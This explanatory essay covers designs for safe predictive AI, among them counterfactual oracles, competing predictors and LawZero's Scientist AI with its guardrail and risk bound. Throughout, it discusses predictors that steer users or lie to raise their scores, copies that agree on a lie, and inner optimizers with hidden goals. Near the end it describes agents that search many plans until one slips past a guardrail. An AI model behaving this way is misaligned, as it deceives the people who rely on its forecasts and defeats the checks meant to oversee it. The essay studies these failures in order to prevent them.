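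A system can have one kind of safety and lack another. A model that has only been pretrained has never received a reward for influence, but it becomes dangerous if a program executes its forecast of what a criminal would type. Reinforcement learning might give an image classifier an undesirable goal, but the classifier could never act on it because it can only sort photographs into folders. Developers can examine how they trained a model before they release it, but safety as queried can change with every prompt, and safety as deployed can change with every tool or permission an operator adds.

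## Designs that keep a predictor from gaining by its influence

Researchers have proposed several ways to train a predictor so that it is safe even when people read and act on its answers. One design scores only answers that nobody reads. Another makes predictors compete, so that none of them gains from a more predictable world. A more ambitious design, the Scientist AI, keeps the results of released predictions out of training. All of these designs try to remove the influence term from the gradient of the expected loss while keeping the accuracy term.

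### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A user asks a question, and the oracle's answer goes into a sealed file. A random draw then decides whether the user reads it. Usually the user does, and the oracle gets no score. Perhaps once in a hundred questions, the answer stays hidden from everyone, and a program scores it once the outcome is known.

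Let ε be the chance that an answer stays hidden, and let q₀ be the chance of the event when nobody reads a forecast. With the squared loss, the expected loss of a forecast p is

ε × [q₀(1 − p)² + (1 − q₀)p²],

and its slope is 2ε(p − q₀). The influence term has gone because q₀ does not depend on p. The lowest loss is at p = q₀, which is the honest answer about a world where nobody reads the forecast. This holds even for an oracle that understands its readers perfectly and searches for the best-scoring answer, because no reader's reaction ever affects the score for that answer.

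In the intensive-care example, the counterfactual oracle gets its best score by forecasting the 90% risk of death that patients face without extra care. When the hospital reads that forecast, it gives the care and the risk falls to 20%. Anyone who checked the oracle's published forecasts against outcomes would think it was badly wrong, but the hospital needs to know the risk without extra care.

This design requires some forecasts to stay hidden. If the hospital hid one forecast in a hundred, 100 of every 10,000 such patients would go without extra care, and about 70 more of them would die than with it. The hospital could use their outcomes to estimate the 90% risk with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and halving that error would take four times as many patients. Hiding a share-price forecast harms nobody, but at the same rate, 1,000 scored answers would still require about 100,000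 questions.

The oracle's answers can also be wrong once people read them. Suppose the earlier event, whose chance is 0.3 + 0.25p after a public forecast p, has a 30% chance when no forecast appears. The oracle forecasts 30%, but publishing that forecast raises the chance to 37.5%, and users have to correct for the difference themselves. The design is even less suited to questions about what happens when someone uses the answer. If a programmer asks for a repair that will work, the oracle's answer can't be scored when nobody tries the repair, unless a program tests it in isolation.

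The draw has to come after the answer and be unpredictable. Otherwise the oracle could tell when its answer would be read instead of scored, and it would have no incentive to answer honestly in those cases. The design also assumes that the oracle is myopic, since otherwise it could use the answers people read today to make tomorrow's hidden questions easier. Selection among oracles could have the same effect even if none of them planned ahead. If developers compared several oracles by their hidden scores over a year, they might keep the one whose published answers had made its part of the world more predictable.

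### Why separate forecasts for each option invite lies

The predictor would still have an incentive to steer the intensive-care unit's choice of treatment if the unit asked for a separate forecast for each treatment and scored only the forecast for the one it gave. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem arises generally when there is only one predictor.

In their example, which Hudson retells, option A leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and option B 25% of the time. The decision maker picks whichever option has the better forecast. The score is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

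| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option chosen | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | A | log 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | B | 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562 |

The lie earns the better score because option B's outcome is easier to predict and the false forecast for A is never put to the test. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor solves this problem if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. (A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to say which are good.)

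Other researchers found ways around the result, each with a drawback. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get honest forecasts by choosing at random, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. A hospital using this method would sometimes have to choose a treatment it believed to be terrible, and the rarer it made that choice, the more data it would need. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the expert choose the option and receive a reward in proportion to how good the result is. That works only if the decision maker can state exactly how good every result would be, and the difficulty of doing so is much of what makes AI hard to align.

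### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and pay each for beating the others. Predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − the average of s(pⱼ) over the other predictors,

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score for the option chosen. These scores always add up to zero. If a decision makes the outcome easier to predict, it helps the predictor and its rivals equally, so the gain cancels. For each option, the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast that any predictor gave, and then takes the option that looks best.

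The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example with one rival, who is honest.

| The predictor's report | Option chosen | Its own log score | The rival's log score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about both | A | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Claims 20% for A | A | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| Claims 60% for B | B | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

The lie that worked for a single predictor now fails, because the rival honestly reports 50% for option A and the decision maker still ranks A first. If both predictors claimed 20% for A, the decision maker would choose B and both would score zero. But either of them could then report the truth about A, get A chosen and win by 0.223. In the intensive-care unit, if one predictor claimed a 95% risk of death with extra care and its rival honestly forecast 20%, the hospital would give the care. The false forecast would then have an expected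 squared loss of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the honest one.

Hudson proves that honest reporting by every predictor is an equilibrium, so no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker chooses the option they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this property must have this zero-sum form, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the same incentive by accident.

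A decision maker who does not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average all the forecasts instead. With two predictors, this also works if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, a single honest predictor may be unable to raise an average that the others have pushed down. In the preprint version of the paper, Hudson shows that averaging works again if predictors can form groups, because all the others can then exploit a dishonest one together.

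Predictors have a weaker incentive to be honest about options that nobody takes, because forecasts for those options are never scored. A large lie is still risky, since a rival could forecast a better outcome for that option, get it chosen and outscore the liar. The decision maker could make the incentive strict by always choosing an option on which the predictors disagree. But real predictors always disagree slightly, so in practice this rule would choose almost at random.

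The list of options also has to be detailed enough. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. A predictor could still steer the diner towards a cheap meal by forecasting that they won't enjoy it. If the list is long, the decision maker can split it in half, ask for forecasts for each half, keep the better half and repeat. A million options would take about 20 comparisons.

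### What happened in a small simulation

Hudson tested competition in the simulation described earlier, where an ordinary predictor learned to steer users because its training took into account how each forecast affected their choices. The simulated world had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities.

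Hudson made the same kind of model compete with itself in two ways. In the exact version, it competed against a copy that gave identical forecasts, which the training program held fixed. In the other, dropout, which randomly deletes parts of the network, produced two slightly different forecasts from one model. In both versions, accuracy improved for the actions users chose and across all eight actions. Users' results kept improving after those of users with the ordinary predictor had levelled off, and the differences were statistically significant.

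Let Dₐ be the probability that the user chooses action a, and let sₐ and s′ₐ be the scores of the model and its copy for that action. The model's expected reward is the sum of Dₐ(sₐ − s′ₐ) over all actions. Changing a forecast affects this reward through accuracy, by changing sₐ, and through influence, by changing Dₐ. The change in Dₐ is multiplied by sₐ − s′ₐ, which is zero for identical copies, so the influence term disappears.

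A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. The exact version reduced the steering about as well as removing the gradient through the user's choice, as the formula predicts. The dropout version worked faster than removing the gradient and left the model more accurate. Hudson guesses that when two forecasts for an action differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the user chooses that action, so actions the user had stopped choosing come back into use. The results changed little with a different scoring rule, with more than two predictors, or with averaged forecasts.

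The simulation supports the theory, but its world was built to match the theory. The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that all the predictors know the true probabilities. An invented example shows how this can fail. Option X succeeds 10% of the time and option Y 35%. Both predictors know the figure for Y, but only one knows the figure for X, and its rival reports 50% for X. The decision maker averages the forecasts. If the informed predictor honestly reports 10% for X, the average is 30%, the decision maker takes Y, and both predictors score zero. If it reports 21% instead, the average rises to 35.5% and the decision maker takes X, the worse option. The informed predictor then wins by 0.325 because it knows more about X than its rival does.

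A more careful rival would allow for this, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, and Hudson leaves it to future work. Two copies of one model would have similar knowledge, but they could also agree on a lie. Each would then score zero, as they would if both were honest. Only the incentive to outscore the other would lead a copy to break the agreement, and copies that reason identically might never act on it.

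### The Scientist AI's data and training

The Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a predictor with no goals, changes what a predictor learns from as well as how it is scored. Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language, along with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a broad starting point and the given evidence.

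Before training, a program rewrites every source so that each record is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company's claim that its product is safe. The program records that the company made the claim on a certain date and leaves open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements go in as plain facts. Users can then ask the model what is true as well as what somebody would say, whereas a model trained to continue text learns only the latter.

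Most writing consists of claims, so the Predictor's data would contain few plain facts outside science and mathematics. The design therefore includes a second model, the Explainer, which proposes hidden causes for each record. When a record contains a claim, those causes must include whether the claim is true. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 50%, and each of three sources would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. If all three make the claim independently, its probability rises to 98.5%, but if two of them copied the third, it rises only to 80%. Learning to explain the records this way pushes the Predictor to estimate whether the claim itself is true.

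In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he expects this approach to produce a lopsided kind of honesty. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Given enough data and computing power, users could trust a confident answer, but the system might still report being unsure about something it could have worked out. He considers this sufficient for safety decisions because an operator can refuse any action unless the system is confident that it is harmless.

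Training uses a fixed dataset. Events after the Predictor releases an answer cannot alter its parameters during that training run, and developers may choose between saved versions only by measuring them on the same fixed data. They may add records of later events to the dataset for a new Predictor, but only as ordinary evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. It rules out reinforcement learning on the results of the Predictor's answers and, less obviously, keeping whichever version forecast best after release.

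The formal definition relies on symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor the same way after swapping the labels of two futures that share the same past and that the starting assumptions treat as equally likely. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves one step up or down at a time, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step makes itself true. A Predictor could use such forecasts to push the number towards 10 from either side. After a swap of up and down, the same Predictor would push it towards −10. Training that treats the two Predictors alike favours neither destination.

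The symmetry doesn't protect against pushing the number towards zero, because that looks the same after the swap. It also doesn't make a Predictor accurate, since one that always answered 50% would satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify the property by observing a system's behaviour.

### How the Scientist AI releases an answer

The Predictor has to treat its released answers as interventions, as a player in prize-or-frog should treat the choice of box. Releasing a forecast can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but gives it no new evidence about the past. The Predictor can therefore calculate what would happen if it released a given number, without that calculation feeding back into its training.

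A separate program, the scaffold, uses these calculations to look for a forecast that will still be right after its release. For the newspaper and the bank, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, the scaffold has to choose by an explicit rule, such as taking the forecast that would lead to the fewest bank runs. The choice still requires a view about which outcome is better, but people can inspect that view because it is written in code instead of hidden in a network.

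A bad rule for choosing forecasts can still do harm. Under the paper's design, if no forecast would come true, the scaffold may choose the one that comes closest. In the intensive-care unit, a forecast of exactly 70% leads to a risk of 90%, a gap of 20 points, while any higher forecast leads to a gap of at least 50. The scaffold would therefore choose 70%, as a score-seeking predictor would, and every patient would go without extra care. The hospital would do better to ask for the risk under each treatment, which a disinterested Predictor has no incentive to misreport.

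Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also applies a guardrail: it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm.) If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. For example, an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2% would increase the log-odds by about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

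Small risks can still accumulate. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects were additive, the guardrail would release them all, and the risk would go from 1% to about 60%. The safety argument therefore requires that the whole series of released answers be acceptable when an ideal reasoner runs the guardrail. It also requires that withholding an answer be the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency.

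### The bound on dangerous predictors

An ideal reasoner may be safe, but training never quite reaches one. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor on the way. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its released answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm above a limit set by the designers. The central result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

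All the Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into bands with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall dangerous share is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either.

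As an example with invented numbers, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the dangerous share by 100 million instead of 1,000, the limit would be 10%. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether R_shell and C_bad are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Bengio's talk illustrated this with Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper applies the same reasoning to a mental-health chatbot's guardrail, which would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share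 making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper presents that figure only as an illustration. Independence is hard to defend for a neural network, where a single flaw can affect thousands of answers. If one Predictor in a thousand had a general tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, the dangerous share would be about 10⁻³. According to the technical appendix, dangerous errors could be far less rare if they lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

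According to the paper, C_bad should be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. Go programs find winning sequences only because their training rewards winning. Without a comparable reward for harm, dangerous Predictors could become more common only if danger happened to correlate with something training does favour. Consequence-invariance makes a small C_bad more plausible but doesn't prove it, and the theorem assumes a limit on C_bad.

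Nobody appears to have measured either number, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers can't draw accurate networks at random and count the dangerous ones, because random initialisation almost never produces an accurate network. The paper suggests sampling methods from statistical physics and deliberate searches for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. Researchers could also test whether quantities that guide training, such as the size of the gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. If they did, C_bad could be large.

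### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound concerns goals that arise inside a single Predictor. The paper excludes several other sources of harm, which the table illustrates with invented cases.

| Excluded | How harm could still occur |
|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | The data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, so the Predictor rates it as safe. |
| Misuse | Someone removes the guardrail and uses accurate forecasts to plan an attack. |
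| Adversarial queries | A user words a request so that the Predictor underrates its danger. |
| Scaffolds built on top | A company uses the Predictor to choose actions for an agent. |
| Interacting predictors | Several systems forecast the same market and respond to one another. |

The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where someone has chosen the data or starting assumptions so that even an ideal reasoner's answers would do harm. Danger is measured by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count as a danger.

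### Objections to the Scientist AI

One objection is that training could produce an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues its own goal while the visible answers look honest. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer would have to do harm through the network's answers. Either people could find its planning in the explanations, or it would have to underrate danger consistently over many queries, which raises the training loss and is the behaviour the bound covers. They admit that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. Their reply also depends on the assumption that such networks are rare, because an inner optimizer is the kind of single cause that would coordinate many errors.

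Another objection is that nobody has specified how to sort facts from claims. The paper lists requirements for this step but gives no finished algorithm. When asked at his talk about attackers who plant false data, Bengio answered that anything uncertain would go in as a claim. A planted falsehood would then count only as evidence that somebody wrote it, which limits the damage, but this doesn't help if the sorting program makes systematic errors. When asked which part might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that a statement inside the model could drift from its ordinary meaning. If statements about "harm" drifted this way, a guardrail that relied on the model's estimate of harm would be using an honest estimate of something else. He has arguments that this drift shouldn't happen but can't rule it out, and he proposes tests for it.

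*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an independent critique, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that if it did succeed, it would have the same alignment failures as agents. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly avoids this problem because the Predictor represents its own released answers and their effects. The objection about alignment failures is harder to answer, because the exclusions do not govern how people use a very capable and honest predictor.

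Cost and timing may be the most serious obstacles. In April 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin told Bengio that critics worried the approach could arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio replied that the design can reuse most existing data and techniques and need not cost more than ordinary training. But the guarantee requires a Predictor trained only on the sorted data, so LawZero can't obtain it cheaply by adapting an existing language model. Experiments with adapted models could still provide evidence that the method works.

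Bengio expected the next year or two to require a lot of engineering. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's suggestion that an honest predictor might be more capable than current models, because companies would then have a reason to build one. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to current methods. He also argued that the stakes justify trying several approaches even if none is certain to work.

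The published evidence so far is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes experiments LawZero proposes to run. In September, Lu and Bengio presented the Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and one layer of protection alongside independent checks, monitoring and limits on what an agent can access. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, described the system as still being built.

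### Turning the predictor into an agent

In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio made the stronger claim that similar mathematics could show how to modify the Predictor's training to produce an agent with the same kind of guarantee. The agent would estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions based on those estimates. This would meet the objection that customers want agents, but the July paper doesn't establish Bengio's claim. Agents are outside its scope, and according to the paper, training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design removes. LawZero describes extensions to agents as current research.

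Such an agent would share some problems with other predictors used to choose actions. The chance that an action succeeds depends on who makes the later moves, so each question would have to specify that the agent will make them. Searching through many plans also gives the guardrail more chances to approve a dangerous one than answering a user's questions does. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand, with independent errors. An agent that proposed a thousand different dangerous plans would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that passed. The search would pick out the Predictor's mistakes without any deception on the Predictor's part. Bengio acknowledged in his talk that designers would have to keep agents from exploiting the guardrail in this way, and said he had plans for doing so.
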